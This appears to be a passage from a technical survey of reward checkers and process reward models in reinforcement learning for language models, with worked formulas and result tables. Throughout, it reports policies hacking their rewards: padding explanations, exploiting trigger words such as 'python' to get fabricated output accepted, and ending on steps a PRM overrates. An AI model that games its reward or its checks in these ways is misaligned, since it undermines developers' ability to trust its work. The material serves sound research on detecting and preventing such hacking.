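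However, the ratio depends heavily on the factor u. The sufficiency score and the checker with 15 per cent noise have similar selection errors and did similar damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). Their slopes differ because the sufficiency runs did that damage in fewer useful steps. Refitting the same 13 runs on selection error alone reverses the order, with slopes of 0.60 for over-generous checkers and 0.76 for over-strict ones. In this set of runs, over-generous checkers did more harm per useful step but not over a whole run.

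### What a second implementation confirmed

The team rewrote the training code in a different framework and repeated the experiment in eight further configurations, some with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The policy trained on the sufficiency score ended below the one trained on the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, and it cited more features every time. The outcome check again gave no signal in many steps, this time 113 of 150, and the outdated and coarse checkers were again harmless.

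These runs support the claim about over-generous checkers better than the original runs do. In one matched set, the damage was 0.122 with the recall-only score and 0.083 with the sufficiency score, but only 0.018 with 15 per cent noise. The fitted slopes were 0.565 and 0.175, a ratio of 3.2, though its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Sufficiency damage averaged 0.218 in the original runs and ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. For one new run, the original formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the result was 0.084. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, their numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the gap. They argue that a policy must reach a certain level of competence before it learns to pad, because giving Phi a better start raised the damage from 0.017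 to 0.087. That difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the evidence for this threshold is weak.

A second run with the outcome check lost 0.094, as much as the sufficiency runs, while its proxy score stayed at the maximum. The few updates that remain in such a run do not depend on the quality of the reasons, so the reasons can drift without changing the reward.

These results come from models of about 4 billion parameters on one family of synthetic gates. An 8-billion-parameter model didn't fit in memory. In the original set, the runs with the outcome check, the recall-only score, the judge and two of the three noise levels used a single seed. The team also trained on 14 real public policies, but these were so easy that even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and no checker did measurable damage.

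A separate test on real access policies showed that the reward, though computed exactly, tolerates some padding that a careful reader would not. The model that had learned to pad had the highest average F1 score of the six tested, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained model, though the difference was within the margin of error. Real policies often have few features, so citing nearly all of them lowers F1 only slightly, just as citing all three features still earned 0.80 in the example above.

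### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Answer checkers have similar faults. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, and introduced errors into a perfect answer check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
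|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. For example, when the checker rejected everything in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers did much more harm if the policy could learn what triggered the acceptance.

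The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different habits. A response can begin with "Certainly" and still contain sound arithmetic, so training stalled once every response passed. With "python", the policy wrote something like a program and then made up the program's output. Egashira and colleagues quantify this difference by the average true advantage of responses that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this average was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

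They conclude that a checker's error rate before training doesn't predict the result. Arunkumar and colleagues say that selection error answers this problem, but for a pass-or-fail check it is only the error rate in another form. Suppose the check accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. Comparing a random right answer with a random wrong one gives

$$s = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

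The first term covers pairs where the check misjudges both answers, and the bracket covers ties. Egashira and colleagues also tested a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided check, so it had a lower selection error, but it produced worse policies.

Selection error also depends on which texts the team tests. The access-control audit revealed the danger of padding because its test set included padded explanations. An audit of the arithmetic checker would have missed the "python" trigger unless its test set included that trigger.

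The error rate is a better guide when errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of GRPO that learning depends on the sign of 1 − a − b, which equals 1 − 2s. If it is positive, noise slows learning without changing the end result, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. In the coding experiments accompanying *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, wrong acceptances did more harm than wrong rejections, even when 1 − a − b was the same. This agrees with the access-control finding about over-generous checkers.

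The effect of noise also depends on which scores it changes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write code and randomly reversed some test results. Reversing the results for a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when p is below one half. At a reversal rate of 20 per cent, the observed loss was within one percentage point, although the confidence interval allows for a loss of almost three.

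Reversing results for single responses changes the ranking inside a group, and doing so at a rate of 10 per cent lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. The noise in the access-control experiment is closer to this kind and affected about 80 per cent of responses, so its heavy losses don't contradict the smaller losses that Plesner and colleagues found.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the literature that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. Accepting wrong answers does not always make the trained model worse. In one study they review, incomplete test suites raised the training reward by accepting wrong programs, but accuracy on new problems did not fall. They also find that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4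 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

### Correcting a checker with occasional audits

Most developers have no exact program to run alongside training, and their logs can't replace one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. If the checker gives the same rewards in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same records, so no monitor that reads only those records can distinguish the two cases. The access-control audit avoids this limit because it uses texts whose true reward is known.

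Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker read only the last two digits. The prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and adjusted the updates to make the wrong ones less likely. This raised the share of correct answers to 95.2 per cent, close to the 97.2 per cent achieved by auditing all accepted answers.

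The amount of auditing needed depends on the fault. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one step in ten, most policies that would have stalled learned the task. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use the checker on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

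## Adding step scores to an outcome check without changing the goal

An answer check is hard to exploit but often gives the policy nothing to learn from. A process reward model (PRM) always provides feedback, but the policy can exploit its errors. Cheng and colleagues used a PRM for most of the reward and added reference answers for a tenth of the problems. Another option is to check every answer and add the step scores as a bonus, but the policy may then pursue the bonus at the expense of getting the answer right. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to design a bonus that avoids this, and recent work applies their idea to language models.

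### A bonus that cancels out

Their method is potential-based shaping. A potential Φ gives a number to each state, which here means the problem and the solution so far. A step from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, set to 1 in the examples below. If the potential is a PRM's score, a step earns a bonus for raising the score and a penalty for lowering it.

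Suppose the potential is 0.3 before the first step, then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0 once the response is finished. The four bonuses are +0.2, −0.3, +0.6 and −0.8, which add up to −0.3. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is minus the starting potential. Any other response to the same problem also gets a total of −0.3, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best.

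Without the zero at the end, the PRM's last score of 0.8 would stay in place and the bonuses would add up to 0.5, the last score minus the first. The policy could then raise its total by ending on a step that the PRM overrates. In the Berkeley tests, the policy trained on Skywork's last step score did this while getting almost no answers right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the share of logically valid steps as the potential, and argues that the guarantee makes PRMs a principled source of step rewards. But the guarantee covers only differences between potentials, and most of the PRM rewards that policies have exploited were raw scores, or sums or minimums of them.

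### A test on existing solutions

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two extensions of this theory to training with both an answer check and a PRM. The simpler one, generalised reward matching (GRM), subtracts the response's average step score from each of its step scores. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 average 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. If a response consists of ten correct but pointless steps, each step gets zero, so padding adds no reward.

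The second method, ADOPS, changes scores only where they would otherwise alter which responses rank highest. It keeps a wrong response's total just below that of the best correct response, and raises the totals of correct responses that would otherwise be too low.

The team tested both on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 exam questions, with each step labelled 1 or −1. They added the step labels to the outcome reward and checked which solutions had the highest total for their question. The table gives percentages of all solutions. "Differences" is an earlier method that rewards the change between adjacent step scores.

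| Step reward | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Differences | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With the original labels, about 30 per cent of the top-scoring solutions were wrong. This happens because a wrong solution with 12 good steps scores 12, while a right one with 5 good steps scores 6. The 44.8 per cent figure is less worrying, since a right solution can miss the top score when another right solution is longer.

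Forbes and colleagues present their methods' perfect results as a practical demonstration, but GRM's result follows from arithmetic. Its step rewards always add up to zero, so a solution's total reward is just its outcome reward. The team didn't train a model, so the test shows that raw PRM scores create a bad incentive, but not that a policy learns better without that incentive.

### What the guarantee leaves out

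The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which no finite training run is certain to find. The effect of a bonus on a finite run depends on how the algorithm divides the bonus among the steps.

Algorithms commonly credit each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on. The later bonuses then cancel too, and each step's return is the outcome reward minus the potential just before the step. If the response in the first example is right and earns 1, its four steps have returns of 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. The second step lowered the potential from 0.5 to 0.2 but still gets a positive return. Subtracting the potential doesn't change the average update over many samples, and a good potential only makes the update less noisy. If the policy never solves a problem, the average update from the reward is still zero, so shaping used this way doesn't help where an answer check is least informative.

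Normalisation within a group causes another problem. Ordinary GRPO gives each response one total reward and subtracts the group's average. The shaping bonuses add up to the same amount for every response, so subtracting the average removes them. The process version of GRPO normalises the step rewards before adding them up, so the bonuses no longer cancel. Suppose a four-step response and a two-step response both have bonuses that add up to −0.3. The average over the six steps is −0.1, and subtracting it adds 0.1 to every step. The longer response now has a total of +0.1 and the shorter one −0.1, which rewards the policy for writing more steps.

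GRM can reward a wrong answer more than a right one, because the average it subtracts depends on later steps. Suppose the first two steps each score 1. The response can continue with two steps that score −1 and reach the right answer, or with two that score 1 and reach a wrong one. Over the whole response, the right answer gets a total of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. But if the algorithm counts only the rewards from the third step on, the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one gets 0. Crediting every step with the whole response's total restores the guarantee, but the bonuses then sum to zero, so the policy learns nothing from them.

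### When steps and outcomes favour the same action

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition under which a process reward is safe in this sense. At any point h in a response, let 𝒜*_process(h) be the set of next actions that allow the highest total process reward, and 𝒜*_outcome(h) the set that allow the best outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

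$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{at every } h$$

The condition depends on everything an action leads to, not only on the step's own score, and a tie is enough to break it. Under the minimum rule in the Berkeley tests, the empty sentence scored 1.0, the most a flawless solution could score. The policy therefore could not get a higher process reward by attempting the problem.

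Potential-based shaping meets the condition automatically. For other process rewards, developers can check it only if they already know the best actions. Wu and colleagues therefore built a task where a program can compute the best actions. In it, an agent pays to use various tools and must then identify a hidden target. When the team brought the process reward closer to the outcome-optimal preferences, the trained policies' decisions shifted the same way. They also note that this kind of optimality doesn't guarantee that a finite training run converges.

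Shaping that meets the condition preserves any faults in the outcome reward. If a checking program accepts a list of train names as a logical rule, shaping leaves the incentive to submit such a list unchanged. The same is true of right answers reached through unsound working, which developers often want step scores to discourage.

### Progress under another policy

To learn which steps helped, the policy needs feedback that doesn't cancel. Setlur and colleagues get it from a step's progress under a separate policy, the prover, and give each step an effective reward of

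$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where Q^π is the trained policy's chance of success after the step, A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance, and α is a weight. The change is a difference of potentials, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. If training credited a step with all later progress as well, the sum would reduce to the final outcome minus the prover's chance before the step, which contains no new information about the step. They credit each step only with its own progress.

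This also explains why the prover has to be different from the policy being trained. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm already computes the trained policy's own progress, so adding it again gives the same update as the outcome reward alone.

However, the combined reward can favour the wrong step. Suppose the policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time after one step and 70 per cent after another, but the first lowers the prover's chance of success by 0.1 and the second raises it by 0.3. With α = 1, the steps score 0.7 and 1.0, so training favours the worse one. Setlur and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the progress term resembles imitation of the prover and that the reward must include the policy's own chance of success for the policy to surpass the prover.

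They trained models to predict the prover's progress and used them with Gemma 2 policies of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with these models needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher. Earlier automatically labelled PRMs had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 per cent. Good provers included policies that choose the best of a few samples from the policy being trained, and even some policies weaker than it. The reinforcement learning gains are among the best results for process rewards in training, though they were measured against a learned outcome model and not an answer check.

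### PRPO: shifting the step scores

Other teams have combined PRM scores and answer checks more directly, without trying to meet the strict condition. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, split each response at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token, and have a PRM score each segment. Every token in a segment with score r gets the advantage

$$A = \frac{r-0.5}{0.289} + (R-\bar R)$$

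where R is the response's outcome reward and R̄ the group average. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. The PRM is the one that gave full marks to an empty sentence at Berkeley. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems for two Qwen2.5 mathematics models.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
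| GRPO with answer check | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Average step score added to outcome reward | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

The PRM seems to help, but the method of combining it with the outcome check makes little difference. PRPO beats the simple average by two problems on the smaller model and five on the larger. Running the PRM lengthened each training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

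Under this formula, the PRM term can outweigh the outcome term. Outcome rewards are 1 and −1, apart from a length penalty. If half the group is right, a wrong response has an outcome term of −1. A segment score of 1 adds 1.73, for a total of +0.73, so training reinforces the segment even though the answer is wrong. If every response is wrong, only the PRM term is left. When the team trained the larger model on that term alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings.

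The method is also fragile. When the team used the mean and standard deviation of the sampled scores instead of fixed values, accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. Dividing responses into equal segments reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 29.8 per cent, and dividing them at random reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

### VeriGate: step scores where every answer is wrong

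*VeriGate* uses the PRM only when the answer check provides no signal because every response in the group is wrong. For a token in step j of response i, the advantage is

$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_i^{\text{GRPO}} & \text{if some answers are right and some wrong}\\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)} & \text{if all are wrong}\end{cases}$$

where c_{i,j} is the sum of the PRM scores from step j to the end, and c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of these sums in the group. If every answer is right, the PRM stays off. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

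| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with answer check | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate with the PRM always on | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting when the PRM is used matters far more than how its scores are combined. The restriction raised the accuracy of the product rule by almost 17 points. VeriGate's lead over GRPO is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper reports an improvement of about 20 per cent, but this is the average of the relative gains on six benchmarks, and most of it comes from an 84 per cent gain on one of them. VeriGate's average accuracy is three points higher than GRPO's, and 1.6 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

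The PRM still has a lot of influence. After an epoch of ordinary GRPO, the smaller policy still got no reward on 40 per cent of MATH prompts and 78 per cent of prompts from DAPO-MATH, a harder set. The PRM would decide the update on all of these. The paper's measurements show that the PRM is least accurate on such problems, where it gives many correct solutions low scores.

On a set of hard prompts, the policy trained on the product rule scored 0.51 with the PRM used in training but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's PRM. The VeriGate policy scored 0.20 and 0.14 with the same two PRMs. This suggests that the VeriGate policy relied less on the quirks of one PRM, but the two policies got almost the same share of answers right, at only 1.7 and 1.6 per cent.

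The paper proves that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a trick shifts or rescales all the summed scores in a group equally. But a trick used in only some responses can still raise their advantages. For example, if every step scores 0.8, the summed score at the first step is 8 in a ten-step response but 4 in a five-step one, so padding a response can make its first step look better.

### PAPO: judging only the right answers

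Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, apply process scores to the responses that VeriGate leaves alone. A language model compares each right response with a reference solution and marks its reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. This is a mark for the whole solution, so it doesn't show which step was at fault. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \frac{p_i-\mathrm{mean}_C(p)}{\mathrm{std}_C(p)}$$

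where r is the outcome reward, p the judge's mark and C the set of right responses. The second term is zero for wrong responses, so they can't gain from sounding convincing. When every answer is right, the first term vanishes but the second still favours better reasoning.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the judge's marks alone reached 44.0 per cent accuracy on OlympiadBench in 300 steps. Its responses then grew longer, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. With an answer check alone, accuracy peaked at 46.3 per cent and then declined to 43.0. With PAPO, it reached 51.3 per cent. Across five models with three runs each, PAPO beat the answer check in 28 of 30 comparisons.

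Multiplying the judge's mark by the outcome reward reached only 46.7 per cent. This method normalises both signals together, so in a group with right and wrong answers, the difference between right and wrong is so large that the judge's mark has little effect. Normalising the marks separately, but over all the responses, reached 49.6 per cent.

The team also tested whether any score that distinguishes between right answers would work. Random scores did worse than the answer check alone. Rewarding length among right answers briefly reached 47.0 per cent, then fell to 40.5. The content of the judge's marks therefore mattered. On 332 right answers, those marks matched the majority of three human annotators 94.6 per cent of the time.

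The team used groups of eight, in which a right response always gets a higher advantage than a wrong one, however badly the judge marks it. This can fail in larger groups. Suppose a group of 16 has eight right answers, and the judge gives seven of them full marks and the eighth a lower mark. The eighth gets an advantage of 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while the wrong responses get −1, so training would discourage that right answer more than the wrong ones.

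PAPO does change the goal, because it rewards some right answers more than others. This is an advantage over shaping when developers care about the reasoning. PAPO also needs right answers to compare, so it can't help on problems that the policy never solves. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) keeps step scores for wrong responses but shifts them to average zero in each group. This preserves the ranking of the wrong responses and removes any general tendency to overrate them.

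### How much weight to give the steps

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the weight of a process reward in a setting where a program can check the whole solution. A 107-million-parameter model reads short stories about people who trade, lend and break objects. It must work out, for example, who owns an object at the end (deduction), or which event is missing from the story (abduction). The reward is

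$$R = \begin{cases}\lambda P + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where P is 1 if the written reasoning matches the correct reasoning exactly and 0 otherwise. The team tried λ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on two mixtures of training data. With λ = 0, abduction ended below its level before reinforcement learning on both mixtures, and a weight of 0.2 was enough to repair this. Deduction improved most at 0.8.

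GRPO's normalisation may explain why such a small weight λ was enough. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards are 1 for sound reasoning and 1 − λ for unsound reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same for any λ above zero. The size of λ matters only in groups that also contain wrong answers.

The evaluation counted a solution as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer matched, which put a reward for answers alone at a disadvantage. Each setting was run only once. The process score was exact, so the best weight for a PRM that makes mistakes could be much lower.

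### Use in practice

Learned PRMs remain uncommon in reinforcement learning for language models. DeepSeek left them out of R1's reasoning training. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) attributes their limited use to cost and reward hacking. The results from combining step scores with outcome checks probably won't convince large developers either way, because the policies trained with PRPO, VeriGate and PAPO had at most 14 billion parameters.

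Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards already contains a process reward. If three of eight responses begin with the same words, the update to those words combines the advantages of all three. The shared opening therefore gets credit according to how often it led to a right answer, much as in Monte Carlo labelling. They found that differences in how many responses share an opening can distort GRPO's updates. A small correction improved results on reasoning tasks and made performance peak sooner in training, with almost no extra computation and no separate PRM.

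## Process rewards learned from outcome labels alone

Step labels are the main expense of training a process reward model (PRM), whether people write them or a model estimates them from continuations. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) get step scores without step labels. They train an outcome reward model on whole responses marked right or wrong, but define its score as a ratio of the probabilities two language models assign to the response. Because a language model gives each token its own probability, the response's score splits into a score for each token. They call the result an implicit PRM.

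### Why a ratio of probabilities can serve as a reward

The idea comes from the formula for the best policy under the standard training objective, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues also used:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward and β the KL coefficient. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, so it depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

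$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Anyone who had the best policy could therefore recover the reward, apart from a constant that cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

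Each term is one token's log-ratio score, and a step's score is the sum over its tokens.

For example, suppose the reference policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If β is 0.455, then e^(1/β) is 9 and Z is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3. The table goes through an invented response whose second step is a mistake that the third corrects.

| Step | Reference policy's chance of success after the step | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the best policy | Score |
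|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.32 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.68 |

After the first step, the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations rises from 3 to 0.625 × 9 + 0.375 × 1 = 6. The best policy therefore doubles the step's probability, and the step's score is 0.455 × log 2 = 0.32. The three scores add up to 0.50. Adding the constant β log Z, which is also 0.50, gives the reward of 1.

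The scores measure progress, not correctness, so a third step that cancelled the mistake with another mistake would still have scored +0.68.

In practice nobody has the best policy, so Yuan and colleagues train a second language model, π_φ, to take its place. For each labelled response, they compute the total log-ratio, convert it to a probability with a logistic function, and adjust π_φ so that the probability moves towards the label. They then prove that, for any partial response,

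$$\sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le t}\right]$$

where r_φ is the model's score for a whole response. The proof is short. On the right, e^(r_φ/β) is a product of probability ratios. The ratios up to token t are already fixed, and those for the remaining tokens average to 1, because π_φ's probabilities for all possible continuations sum to 1.

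This holds for any pair of language models, including badly trained ones. It guarantees that the scores for partial responses agree with the model's own scores for whole responses, but not that either set of scores is right.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the right-hand side lies between the average score of the continuations, which soft Monte Carlo labels estimate, and the highest score, which hard labels estimate. After the second step in the table, the average reward is 0.125 and the highest possible is 1, while the formula with the true reward gives 0.32. Yuan and colleagues argue that the implicit PRM could therefore avoid the errors of both kinds of label. But a value between two flawed estimates can be further from the truth than one of them, and the proof concerns the learned reward, not the true one.

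The derivation also assumes that the next state depends only on the token the model writes. This assumption fails for agents in unpredictable environments. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends the log-ratio to these agents and to models that have already been trained.

### Accuracy and cost

Yuan and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions marked against an answer key. They also reimplemented Math-Shepherd, which labels steps from continuations, and AutoPSV on the same data. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over three generators and three values of N (4, 16 and 64).

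| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions (DPO) | 50.4% |
| Implicit PRM, trained on single labels (cross-entropy) | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, trained with another preference method (KTO) | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.8% |
| AutoPSV | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without reward training | 45.8% |

The implicit PRM's saving in computation is much larger than its gain in accuracy. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation for data collection and training as the implicit PRM trained on single labels, which was only 0.6 points more accurate. The version trained on pairs was 2.6 points more accurate than Math-Shepherd, but the KTO version did worse than Math-Shepherd.

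In the last row, an ordinary chat model that ranks solutions by its own probabilities did about as well as AutoPSV, so a decent best-of-N score is weak evidence that a model can judge steps.

Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the implicit PRM. Yuan and colleagues caution that step labels may still be useful, since Math-Shepherd's were noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

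An implicit PRM takes more compute to run because the reference model must also process every response. This raised the total compute for sampling and scoring by about half with a 7-billion-parameter generator, but by only a tenth with a 70-billion-parameter one. In these tests, leaving out the reference model made no difference to accuracy.

### PRIME: retraining the PRM at every step

The low cost of outcome labels matters most during reinforcement learning, where a fixed PRM becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Relabelling steps by hand or with continuations would be far too slow to keep up. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update an implicit PRM throughout training with a method called PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all begin as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token initially scores zero. Each round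 then works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, four in the main experiments.
2. An answer check or a test suite marks each response.
3. The system filters out prompts according to how many responses were right.
4. The PRM and the reference model process the remaining responses, and their log-ratio gives every token a score.
5. The PRM trains on the same responses, with the marks from the answer check or test suite as labels.
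6. For each token, the algorithm adds up the PRM scores from that token onwards and compares the sum with the other responses to the prompt. It does the same with the outcome reward and adds the two results to get the advantage.
7. The algorithm updates the policy with these advantages.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems. They compared PRIME mainly with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's outcome reward with the average reward of the other responses. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40 per cent of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with RLOO, so PRIME needed about half the time overall. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after 240 steps, with and without PRIME.

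| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9 for RLOO alone, but RLOO's seven scores average 38.1. The gain from PRIME is therefore between 1.7 and 3.6 points. The better-known gain of 16.7 points is measured from the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes what outcome rewards alone would have achieved.

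To test whether the updates matter, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM on 500,000 extra responses and used it in two runs, freezing it in one and updating it in the other. They measured how often the PRM scored a right response above a wrong one. The frozen PRM's accuracy started high but fell steadily as the policy changed. With updates, accuracy rose and the policy also did better. A PRM that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with no extra data, did better still, perhaps because it learned only from the policy's own responses.

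This is good evidence that updating keeps the PRM accurate. PRIME's labels also come from outside the model, which is an advantage over the method of Huang and colleagues, who updated a reward model using its own scores. But the team measured accuracy on whole responses, so the result isn't direct evidence about the step scores. The answer check was also part of the reward in every run, which limits how much reward a policy could gain by fooling the PRM. The experiment doesn't fully support the claim that PRIME "fundamentally" mitigates reward hacking.

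### Is it the step credit that helps?

One of PRIME's own comparisons raises doubts about where the gain comes from. Write v_φ(y_{<t}) for the sum of the PRM's scores before token t, and r_o for the outcome reward. Without discounting, the credit for token t is

$$r_o(y)+\sum_{s\ge t} r_\phi(y_s)=r_o(y)+r_\phi(y)-v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The team also tried using the PRM only as a baseline, which gives r_o(y) − v_φ(y_{<t}). This did clearly worse and was little better than using no PRM. The two versions differ only by r_φ(y), the PRM's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. So at least in this comparison, the extra benefit came from a learned outcome score and not from finer credit assignment. That would fit the 2022 DeepMind experiment, in which an outcome reward model was a better training signal than the answer key.

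Cui and colleagues describe PRIME's process reward as potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that can't change which policy is best. That guarantee requires the potential to return to zero at the end of the response, but PRIME's bonuses add up to r_φ(y), so they leave the best policy unchanged only if the PRM's ranking of whole responses doesn't conflict with the answer check.

### SPRO: the policy as its own reward model

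PRIME still has to store and train a second model. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, do without it. Their method, SPRO, computes the log-ratio from the policy in training, π_θ, and its starting version. For token t of response i, it uses the running total

$$\tilde R_{i,t}=\sum_{j\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,j}\mid x,y_{i,<j})}$$

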